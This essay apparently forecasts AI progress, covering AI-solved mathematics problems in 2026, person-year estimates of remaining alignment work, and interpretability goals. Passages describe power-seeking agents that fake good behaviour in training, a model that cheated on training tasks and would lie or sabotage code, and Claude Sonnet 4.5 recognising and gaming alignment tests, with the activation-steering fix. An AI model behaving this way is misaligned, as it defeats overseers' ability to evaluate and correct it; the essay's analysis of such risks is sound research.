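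Better-known problems followed in 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026). The conjecture concerns when a polynomial transformation can be undone by another polynomial transformation.

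The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents found that when a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September.

Two more solutions came in October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) includes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) covers the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. AI found a faster algorithm, but it still doesn't run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

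On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero. Knowing where these zeros are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

| Problem | Posed | Solved | Years open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 | proved |
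| Navier–Stokes | 1934 or 2000 | September 2026 | 92 or 26 | smoothness disproved |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | by July 2026 | 87 | disproved |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 | disproved |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | October 2026 | 35 | proved |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | October 2026 | 27 | disproved |

The Navier–Stokes problem has two possible starting dates. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but he did not settle whether they always stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute published the exact statement the prize requires.

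The six problems took an average of 81 years to solve, if Navier–Stokes dates from 1934. These times look ordinary, and nobody could tell from them alone that AI had been involved. However, it is unusual that all six problems were solved within six months of each other.

Choosing six famous solutions after the event exaggerates the change, so a list fixed in advance, such as the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven problems, is safer. Grigori Perelman solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002–2003. The next solution, to the Navier–Stokes problem, came in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis followed less than 11 weeks later.

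At a solution rate of 0.01 a year for each problem, we would expect 1.6 of the seven problems to have solutions after 26 years. Three do, which isn't surprising, since the chance of at least that many is about 20%. The timing is surprising because, with six problems open, the chance of two or more solutions in any given year is about 1 in 700.

Two of the six problems were solved in the first eleven months of 2026, which suggests a rate of about 0.4 per problem per year. At that rate, the half-life of the remaining problems would be less than two years. But an estimate from two events is very rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.4. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because the solutions are the reason for looking at 2026.

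AI may also have brought the Riemann proof forward by less than it seems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it in late November. If the draft is correct, people would have solved the problem at about the same time without AI.

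Computer checking has changed when a solution is accepted. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release, once volunteers had compared the statement it proves with the standard one and run several independent proof checkers. The problem therefore counted as solved before mathematicians had understood the proof, and Alpöge himself wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

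### Solving problems in bulk

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which one unreleased model gave results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it was given, and got a full or partial result on 9%.

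OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, which hardly changes the totals. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers used.

At a rate of 0.01 a year, mathematicians would solve about 40 of 4,000 problems in a year and would need about six years to solve 234. The comparison is loose because the 4,000 problems may be easier than famous conjectures. Leech and colleagues also mention a list of the 500 open problems that AI systems rated most important. The release includes apparent proofs for 90 of them, or 18%, a share that mathematicians would take about 20 years to solve at the same rate.

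If AI solved the same share of Sempere's 206 conjectures, it would solve 37, far above the top of the five-year interval. The simulation draws a separate random number for each conjecture, which treats the solutions as independent. But a single new model can solve many conjectures in the same month, so the true range of outcomes is much wider than the interval. Laplace's rule could fail the five-year test for this reason alone.

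Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. If OpenAI ran the same model for the same time on the roughly 3,600 problems without a result, it would probably solve much less than 6% of them, because the problems easiest for that model already have results. The 6% is therefore not a chance of success per month or per attempt. More solutions would depend on a better model or more computing per problem, so the solution rate could jump when a new model appears and drop again until the next one.

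Two attempts at the Erdős problems can be roughly compared. Quanta Magazine reports that in January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to evaluate 700 problems that the database listed as open. The team solved four (0.6%) and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May, the DeepMind agent solved nine of 353 problems (2.5%). But the May attempt included only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, so a better model may not explain the whole difference.

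Forgotten solutions make it hard to measure the solution rate from the database. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 Erdős problems changed from open to solved. That is about 67 a year from a list of fewer than 1,000, or a recorded rate of at least 6.7% a year. The average rate since Erdős died in 1996 was at most 2.1% a year. AI can't explain much of this difference, because a language model first solved an Erdős problem by itself, with no earlier solution in the literature, in January 2026.

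Part of the explanation is that some of the 111 solutions were years old. The database, which Thomas Bloom launched in 2023, also gathered scattered problems in one place, where more people could find them. The added attention may have raised the solution rate considerably even before AI started solving these problems.

### Rules that depend only on time

A single constant rate can't describe both 2026 and the decades before it. One fix is to use two rates, such as 0.01 a year until the end of 2025 and 0.1 a year from then on. A conjecture that was open at the start of 2026 would then have a 63% chance of being solved within ten years, instead of 9.5% at the lower rate. The process is still memoryless, but the solution rate depends on the calendar date.

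The historical lists can supply the first rate but not the second, as Bolton objected in 2011. Hisano and Sornette expected gradual changes, such as growth in the number of mathematicians. In a model with 2% growth a year, the rate would take more than a century to rise tenfold.

The age-based rule did no better. At the start of 2026, it gave the Riemann hypothesis an even chance of staying open until 2193. It doesn't account for any tools mathematicians have acquired in the meantime.

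People's own forecasts took AI into account, but most were still too cautious. In November 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 38% chance of "yes" on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). In June 2026, the median answer to a harder Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), was December 2035. That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the answer is later than a forecast of the solution itself would be.

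In August 2026, The Decoder wrote that the six open Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought more computing power could change that. In *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, Trefethen (2026) expected to live to see at least one of the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP and Navier–Stokes solved. Two of those three problems had solutions by the end of November.

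After the Navier–Stokes result, not everyone expected more to follow soon. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

With five problems and less than four months left, the historical rate of 0.01 per problem per year would have given a chance of under 2%. The superforecasters' 10% was at least five times as high, and events with a 10% chance do happen. The misses in this period also aren't independent evidence, because nearly all of them depended on the same underestimate of how fast AI would improve.

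Failed attempts were also misleading. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude could not, but it found a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, but Alpöge had a proof about three months later.

Under Laplace's rule, the summer attempt counts as one more failure and lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. That makes sense only if the next attempt resembles the last. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's expertise played a major role in repeated attempts with Claude to get closer to the result, whereas OpenAI's October results mostly came from a simple prompt. A forecaster who counts attempts has to decide whether to restart the count when people use the model differently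 or switch to a new version.

### Which problems AI solves first

Four of the Millennium problems were still wholly or partly open in late November 2026, according to Yam News:

- P versus NP
- the Hodge conjecture, which concerns what kinds of shapes polynomial equations can describe
- the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, on how many solutions in fractions certain cubic equations have
- the mass gap, the unsolved half of a problem about the quantum theory of particle forces

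These four may be harder for AI than the two it solved, but the evidence is weak. In September, OpenAI tried its model on every open Millennium problem. When the agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising and moved agents to it from the other problems. The agents therefore worked much less on the remaining problems, so their failure to solve them is weaker evidence of difficulty than it would be after an equal effort.

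AI's success also depends on the area of mathematics. Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. The mathematician Trefor Bazett, cited by The Decoder, also finds that AI does much better in some areas than in others. A rate estimated from the problems that AI has solved would be too high for conjectures in the areas where it struggles.

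Four of the six famous results in the table are disproofs, whereas Leech and colleagues classify 21% of the October results as counterexamples. A false conjecture can stay open for a long time because mathematicians believe it and spend their effort trying to prove it. Mathematicians generally believed the unit distance conjecture, for instance. An AI system that tries both to prove and to disprove such a conjecture could solve it quickly, even though the long wait made it look very hard. Six hand-picked cases are too few to show that this is common.

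Published successes also leave out failed attempts. In Quanta Magazine, Tao described AI's results in early 2026 as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The October release is unusually informative because OpenAI gave the number of problems it had tried. Without that number, readers couldn't have told from the 372 results whether the model solved most of the problems or very few.

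Trefethen gives a reason to expect the opposite bias, with old problems being the hardest. He speculates that a problem still unsolved after a century of intense effort may have few measurable consequences, leaving mathematicians nothing to work with. The Riemann hypothesis was one of his three examples, and AI solved it before several younger problems. This shows that AI can quickly solve a problem that people couldn't solve for more than a century, though it doesn't refute his idea.

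All of these problems had precise statements, and a computer could check the solutions to most of them, so progress on alignment may not be as fast.

### The work behind Navier–Stokes

OpenAI reports that the group that solved Navier–Stokes had roughly 10,000 agents running at once, and that the proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. Multiplying the two gives about 880,000 agent-hours. If an agent-hour counts as an hour of human work, and a working year has 2,000 hours, the proof took about 440 person-years of work.

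The total is probably too high, even in agent-hours, because not every agent worked on the problem from the start. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler question before OpenAI shifted agents to Navier–Stokes. If the full group worked for only the last 38 hours, the total falls to 380,000 agent-hours, or 190 person-years.

The conversion to human work is much less certain than the number of hours. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, the pieces of words that a language model writes, or close to 100 billion words. A person speaking continuously for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,400 years to say that many. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that the computing cost several million dollars. If it cost $5 million, the same money would pay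 for 25 years of a mathematician's work at $200,000 a year.

A forecast based on work would have depended on which conversion we choose. Suppose mathematicians had already spent 1,000 person-years on the problem, and the chance of a solution follows the Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 from the conjecture data.

| How agents' work converts to human work | Added person-years | Chance of a solution |
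|---|---|---|
| By cost | 25 | 1% |
| By hours | 440 | 17% |
| By words | 5,400 | 60% |

A model based on work gives a useful forecast only if the forecaster knows how much human work an agent replaces, and estimates of that amount differ by a factor of more than 200.

The agents also started from a strategy that people had developed. Luis Martínez-Zoroa introduced it in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, and by 2023 he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had shown that the Euler equations can produce a singularity, a point where the speed becomes unlimited, under an irregular force. The main remaining difficulty was getting the same result with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Whichever conversion is used, the 440 person-years include only the last part of the work.

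OpenAI also had a hint that the problem was ready to be solved. It began the project after hearing rumours that others had resolved two Millennium problems. The rumours turned out to relate to work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on similar equations. People deciding how much effort to put into a problem seldom have such a hint. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens across all the problems it attempted, 170 billion of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Someone budgeting for a problem that might not be solvable yet would have to include the tokens used on those other attempts.

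## Estimates of how much alignment work remains

Bergal offers the time that mathematical conjectures took to resolve as a first guess for similar theoretical problems in AI, but alignment is only partly theoretical. Researchers also train models, test them and look for ways to make them misbehave, which is more like engineering than proving theorems. Some therefore compare alignment with engineering projects and try to estimate how much work is left.

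### Olah's scale of difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a diagram of how hard alignment might be, on a scale with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo (the US programme that landed people on the Moon), P versus NP, and impossible. Each curve shows how one camp spreads its probability over the scale. Anthropic's curve is highest between steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible. People who hold this view think a large engineering effort will probably be enough, but they take seriously the possibility that nothing will be.

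The diagram illustrates an idea from Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, which describes three scenarios:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient.
- In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one.

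Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. When readers asked how likely the company thought each scenario was, a staff member replied that employees' views averaged out to roughly equal probabilities, and that no real evidence yet favoured one scenario over another. The Anthropic curve therefore mostly reflected people's intuitions.

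"As hard as the steam engine" could describe how much work alignment takes or what kind of safety problem it is. One reader took it to mean the amount of work and suggested replacing the scale with a number of person-hours. That number would not show whether people would finish in time. Dickens (2026) argues in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that they could fail even at a problem of that size.

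The amount of work remaining also depends on which AI systems people want to align. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* extends Olah's scale to ten steps and puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, between levels 2 and 3. Alignment methods had reached about the same level at the time. A more capable model might need level 5 methods. On this view, researchers have to keep their methods ahead of each new generation of AI, and an estimate of how much they have finished only makes sense for a stated level of capability.

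### Why Hubinger takes the Apollo level seriously

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that his view was still close to the Anthropic curve. He thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine if developers only have to train away misbehaviour that they can easily detect. But he considers it very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program, because researchers have not yet met the difficulties that would make it that hard. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

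One of these difficulties is overseeing a system that is smarter than its overseers. Developers can find a fault, fix it and check again as long as people can read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. This stops working reliably once the model's work is too complex for people to follow. Hubinger thinks people can still review current models directly.

Developers also need a model to behave well for the right reasons, so that it still behaves well when nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated how likely three possible causes of misalignment were to become catastrophic.

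| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model to predict text makes it misaligned | 5–10% | Mostly not a problem so far, now 1–5% |
| Further training by trial and error brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Trial-and-error training on long real-world tasks creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, because developers have done little of this training |

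For example, a model trained to run a business for years would do better by gathering money and influence. If it had long-term goals of its own, it would also have a reason to behave well during training, to keep developers from changing those goals.

If the three causes are independent, the 2024 estimates give a 32% to 43% chance that at least one becomes catastrophic. Replacing the first estimate with Hubinger's new one lowers this to between 29% and 39%. Hubinger thinks most of the risk comes from more capable models and from a kind of training that developers had barely begun, so the good behaviour of current models makes little difference.

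One reader replied that an aligned model can help align a slightly smarter successor, so researchers may never have to align a model much smarter than the one helping them. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope, but expects the gap between successive models to grow, since AI capabilities are improving exponentially. Another reader pointed out that whether the gap grows depends on how capabilities are measured. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly. Nobody knows which measure better predicts how hard the next model will be to align.

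### Person-years for four problems

Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher, tried to quantify Olah's scale in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (11 March 2026) by asking language models to estimate how many person-years each problem had taken.

| Problem | Period | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
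| P versus NP, so far | 1971 to 2026 | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| AI safety, including alignment, so far | 2001 to 2026 | 3,600 to 27,000 |

For steam engines, Dearnaley counted only people who worked mainly on safety, because engineers had built effective engines long before they learned to prevent explosions. For rocketry, he found it hard to separate safety from other work, so he counted everything. This makes Apollo look larger relative to alignment than it would if he had counted only safety work. About 97% of the rocketry total comes from NASA's programmes between 1958 and 1972.

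Boiler inspectors account for about two thirds of the steam-engine total. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated their work at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years. Multiplying those numbers gives 22,500 to 67,500, so the estimate makes sense only if there were far fewer inspectors for much of the period. Excluding inspection, steam-engine safety took 5,000 to 10,000 person-years of research and engineering. Alignment researchers may already have done more than that.

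Dearnaley also guessed that mathematicians have done between 10% and 50% of the work needed to solve P versus NP, which puts the total at 6,000 to 60,000 person-years. He calls the guess very arbitrary. Even the high figure is less than 2% of the rocketry total, although P versus NP is further along Olah's scale than Apollo. Dearnaley concludes that beyond Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on new ideas rather than how much work it takes. Few people are able to look for such ideas, so in his view money can't easily speed up progress on these problems.

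Dearnaley based the AI safety figure on Stephen McAleese's count of full-time safety researchers. He wanted to include anyone who spent more than a quarter of their time on safety, so he asked Claude and ChatGPT to adjust for the difference. Their estimates ranged from 3,500–7,900 to 12,000–26,000 person-years. He found no clear reason for the disagreement, and wondered whether one of the models was deliberately giving a bad answer. He then added 100 to 1,200 person-years for research on how neural networks learn, and used the lowest and highest totals as the ends of his range. The geometric mean of the two is about 10,000 person-years.

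This total would be easier to check as a number of people, which could be compared with staff lists. If the field has always grown by 20% a year, all the work so far equals about six times the work of the latest year. A total of 10,000 person-years would then mean that about 1,700 people worked full-time on AI safety in the past year, and the full range would mean between 600 and 4,500.

### How Dearnaley reached 10% to 20%

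Dearnaley asked how far steam-engine safety and rocketry had come after the same amount of work. The percentages below are calculated from his totals and use 3.5 million person-years for rocketry.

| Work so far | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 person-years | about 1870, 12–24% complete | 1945, 0.1% complete |
| 10,000 person-years | 1880–1890, 33–67% complete | 1950, 0.3% complete |
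| 27,000 person-years | 1895 or later, at least 90% complete | 1954, 0.8% complete |

By 1870 engineers had good safety valves, and physicists had worked out much of thermodynamics. Dearnaley thinks an optimist could just about argue that alignment has come equally far. Steam-engine safety was nearly finished by 1895, but very few researchers would say the same of alignment now, so he concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety was.

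In 1954 the US Army's Redstone missile had flown 200 miles, and most informed observers would have put a Moon landing decades or generations away. Dearnaley thinks alignment is further along than rocketry was then, partly because investors are betting heavily that companies can build AGI and control it. Their bets are weak evidence about alignment, since investors could be confident that companies will build AGI without having thought much about controlling it.

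Dearnaley says it is easier to think alignment is as hard as P versus NP if you believe that most current work won't carry over to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that success requires an abstract advance hardly anyone is looking for. He doubts both claims, because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and fixing weaknesses until the system is safe enough. But he can't rule out that alignment needs a missing theory, as air safety needed aerodynamics.

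Dearnaley also questions whether a superintelligence would need motivations too complex for it to understand. People can know that evolution gave them love and affection because these helped their ancestors have children, and still have no wish to escape those feelings. But he admits that evolution got only part of what it selected for. People care about their families, but few try to have as many descendants as possible. He wants a better result for AI, and calls the gap between his own experience and a tested method vast and dangerous.

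Dearnaley then reviewed about five years of progress. Researchers once worried that they would have to write down human values as a formula, but language models learn a great deal about those values from text. This solves only part of the problem, because a model can learn what people value without sharing those values. Researchers have also begun to create misaligned models on purpose, to test whether their methods can detect the misalignment. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks and would lie or sabotage code to keep doing so.

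From this he estimated that alignment is about 10% complete, or perhaps 20% if we leave out routine, detailed work that AI might soon do reliably. He calls this a gut feeling, though he is rather certain the figure is below 40%.

Dearnaley's estimate of 10% rests mostly on his judgement, because the counts of person-years are consistent with anything from 0.1% complete to finished, depending on which project alignment resembles. If the 10,000 person-years so far are a tenth of the work, alignment needs about 100,000 in total. Using the full range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years so far, the total is 36,000 to 270,000. This is more than steam-engine safety took and less than a tenth of what rocketry took through Apollo.

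Hubinger and Dearnaley place alignment in roughly the same part of the scale, and both would accept that researchers have learned useful things. They disagree about how much of that knowledge will still apply to a system that people can no longer check. If Hubinger is right that the hard problems have barely appeared, success with current models is a poor guide to how much work is left.

### Five-year projections

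McAleese's data suggest that the field grows by about 20% a year. After five years at that rate, it would be 2.5 times its present size, and researchers would have done 2.5 times as much work in total. At 50% a year, which Dearnaley also considered, the field would be 7.6 times its present size after five years, but researchers would have done only about four times as much work in total, because most of the new researchers would have joined recently.

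The completion dates below extend his calculation, starting in March 2026. They assume that every person-year contributes the same amount.

| | 10% complete now | 20% complete now |
|---|---|---|
| In five years, 20% growth a year | 25% | 50% |
| In five years, 50% growth a year | 40% | 80% |
| Finished, 20% growth a year | 2038 | 2035 |
| Finished, 50% growth a year | 2033 | 2031 |

The right-hand column leaves out the routine work, so 80% there is not 80% of the whole job. Dearnaley expects a lot of slow, detailed work near the end, as there was with steam engines and Apollo, so the later dates may be too early.

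When the field grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate of how much work is done changes the completion date by a limited number of years. At 20% annual growth, alignment would take 13 more years to finish if it were 10% complete and 25 if it were 1% complete. It would take 32 years if it needed as much work as rocketry through Apollo. But by then about 600,000 people would have to be working on alignment, and the field might not be able to keep growing for that long.

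Dearnaley thinks the field could grow by 50% a year because many more people want to join than it can employ. Applications to MATS, a research training programme, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to over 1,220 for summer 2024. MARS, a similar programme, had 319 applicants for January 2025 and 658 for December. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, estimates that the field grows by only about 25% a year. Dearnaley thinks a lack of funding limits growth, and that more grants and training places could fix this. However, the number of experienced researchers is harder to increase than the number of applications, and new people need those researchers to supervise them.

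One reader objected that a person-year of research achieves more today than it did in 1900, since researchers have better tools and can share results faster. Dearnaley agreed, but replied that his 10% rests mostly on progress in the past five years, when researchers already had most of these advantages. That is a fair defence of the projections, but not of the comparison with steam engines. If a modern person-year achieves as much as three did in the nineteenth century, the 10,000 person-years spent on alignment equal 30,000 from that period, which is as much as the highest estimate for steam-engine safety. Alignment would then look harder, because researchers would have spent as much effort without finishing.

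AI assistance could also raise productivity further. If it doubled what each researcher achieved over the next five years, 20% growth would bring alignment from 10% to 40% complete, the same as 50% growth without the extra help. Dearnaley expects AI to help less in alignment than in other fields, because people have to check its work with particular care. An imperfectly aligned system left to finish the job unsupervised might serve its own goals instead of ours. Hubinger strongly supports using AI for this research, but expects people to remain heavily involved in the hard parts.

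The danger from misalignment may depend as much on people's effort as on the problem's difficulty. Transformer reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and significant investment in safety.

### The conjecture rules applied to alignment

The rules for forecasting conjectures can also be used to estimate the chance that alignment will be solved. They require a starting date. Dearnaley counts from 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, so alignment has been open for 25 years. The figures below give the chance of a solution in the next five years. They are only illustrative, because they treat alignment as a single problem with a clear solution, like a conjecture.

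| Rule | Chance within five years |
|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 1.5% |
| Half-life of 117 years | 3% |
| Solution rate of 0.01 a year | 5% |
| Log-uniform difficulty, with rocketry's 3.5 million person-years as the limit | 16% |
| Time-invariant Laplace rule | 17% |
| Power law in total effort, 20% growth a year | 37% |

The Laplace rule calculation is 5/(25 + 5). The power law uses α = 0.5, the value that follows from the conjecture data if effort on conjectures grew by 2% a year. Total work on alignment rises by a factor of 2.49 in five years, so the chance that it stays unsolved is 2.49^(−0.5), or 63%. The log-uniform rule assumes that researchers have done 10,000 person-years of work so far.

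The power law gives a chance 12 times as high as the 117-year half-life does, although α comes from the same kind of data. Most of the gap comes from differences in how fast effort grows. If effort on conjectures grew slowly and effort on alignment grows quickly, five years of alignment research count for as much as several decades of mathematics. The result also depends on α. If effort on conjectures grew by 4.3% a year, α is 0.23 and the chance is 19%. Cotton-Barratt's suggested upper limit of a 30% chance for each tenfold increase in effort gives 13%.

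For the Laplace rule, the starting date matters even more.

| Alignment posed in | Time-invariant Laplace rule | Power law in total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1960, when Norbert Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose | 7% | 37% |
| 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* | 17% | 37% |
| 2016, when AI researchers published a list of concrete safety problems | 33% | 40% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 56% | 49% |

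The power law changes less because, at 20% growth a year, researchers did about 60% of all the work in the past five years. The two memoryless rules don't change. A forecaster could defend any of these dates, and so could get almost any answer between 1.5% and 56% without learning anything new about alignment.

None of the rules accounts for how far researchers seem to be from a solution. The power law is meant for someone who has no idea how much work is left. If Dearnaley's gut feeling that alignment is 10% complete is right, there is almost no chance of finishing within five years at the present growth rate, so someone who trusts it even moderately should put the chance well below 37%.

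### What forecasters count as a solution

Prediction markets and forecasting sites have to define "solved" before anyone can forecast when it will happen. Several of their questions concern Superalignment, a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* would close with a yes if Yudkowsky's public statements showed that he believed the team had met its goal. It would close with a no if the team dissolved before he thought it had succeeded, and the market closed that way. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?* required only a breakthrough that the question's creator considered significant. It also closed with a no in May.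 Both results show that the project ended early, but not that the problem was too hard for it.

Other forecasting questions count alignment as solved if OpenAI says it is. In *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus users whether the company would announce this for superintelligence alignment by the end of June 2027. In September 2025, the estimate from 215 forecasters was 1%. Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* requires OpenAI to say before 2030 that its existing methods would make a superintelligence safe. A promise to develop the methods in time would not count. The market's estimate was 17% in April 2025, but it had only 11 traders.

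Converted to constant yearly rates, the 1% forecast is about 0.006 and the 17% forecast is about 0.04. The lower rate happens to match the rate for a half-life of 117 years. The two groups of forecasters may not disagree about alignment, because their questions have different wording and deadlines. The forecasts may also differ from the chance that alignment is solved, because a company could announce a solution that doesn't work, or find one and not announce it.

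Manifold's *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* also depends on a single company's opinion. It uses the three scenarios from *Core Views on AI Safety*, and Anthropic would have to confidently describe the difficulty of alignment in a way that closely matches one of them. If Anthropic said that fairly simple safety techniques seemed to be enough but still worried about catastrophic misuse, the answer would be the optimistic scenario.

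Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* describes the site's forecasters as not hopeful that the "control problem" will be solved before the first AGI. This goal is broader than alignment because it also allows other methods, such as restricting what an AI system can do.

Agreement among experts would be closer to how mathematicians accept a proof. The Manifold market *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?* stood at 35% in October 2025, with ten traders. The question's creator plans to judge, a year after AGI arrives, whether there is a clear and safe plan that experts accept, mainly by asking three leading AI systems. If misaligned, those systems would have a reason to say the plan was safe.

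## Forecasts of when neural networks will be understood

Claims to have solved alignment are hard to check because people don't agree on what a solution would be. Claims about interpretability are easier to check because researchers can plant a fault in a network and see whether a method finds it, or use an explanation to predict what will change when they switch off part of the network.

How long it will take to understand neural networks depends on what people want to be able to do:

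- Detecting a known kind of fault, such as lying. A method can do this without showing how the fault arises.
- Explaining one behaviour, for example which steps inside a model led to a particular answer.
- Explaining a whole model, well enough to predict what it would do in situations nobody has tried.

### Goals and forecasts since 2023

In October 2023, Anthropic was optimistic about explaining whole models. Its researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that splits another network's activity into features, which are patterns that ideally each stand for one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reported the results, described the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models as "engineering rather than science".

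The clearest dates come from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) it would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he compared to an MRI scan. Both dates are for finding problems in a model, not for explaining the whole model.

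The bet is a better test of Amodei's judgement than the 2027 goal, because a company can miss a goal without its chief executive having made a bad forecast. The goal will also be hard to score, because Amodei doesn't define "most" or "reliably", and "by 2027" could mean the start or end of that year.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful. Researchers in this field try to work out the steps a network computes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he questioned whether this research is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, as he had once believed. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him, he had stopped hoping for a complete explanation of a model, but he thought identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would be a real help alongside other methods.

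On that standard, the chance of detecting a given concept at a given moment is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If a dishonest plan used a telltale concept at ten moments, and the misses were independent, a monitor would almost certainly detect it at least once. But the misses may not be independent, because a method that can't represent a concept will miss it every time.

The most recent target is much shorter-term. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, so by mid-2028 at the latest.

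### Detecting known faults

Interpretability has already helped with one practical problem. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and was behaving well in order to pass them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Anthropic's researchers dealt with this:

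1. They recorded the network's activity on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user.
2. They took the difference between the two as a measure of how strongly the model represents being in a test.
3. They subtracted that difference while the model ran the alignment tests again.

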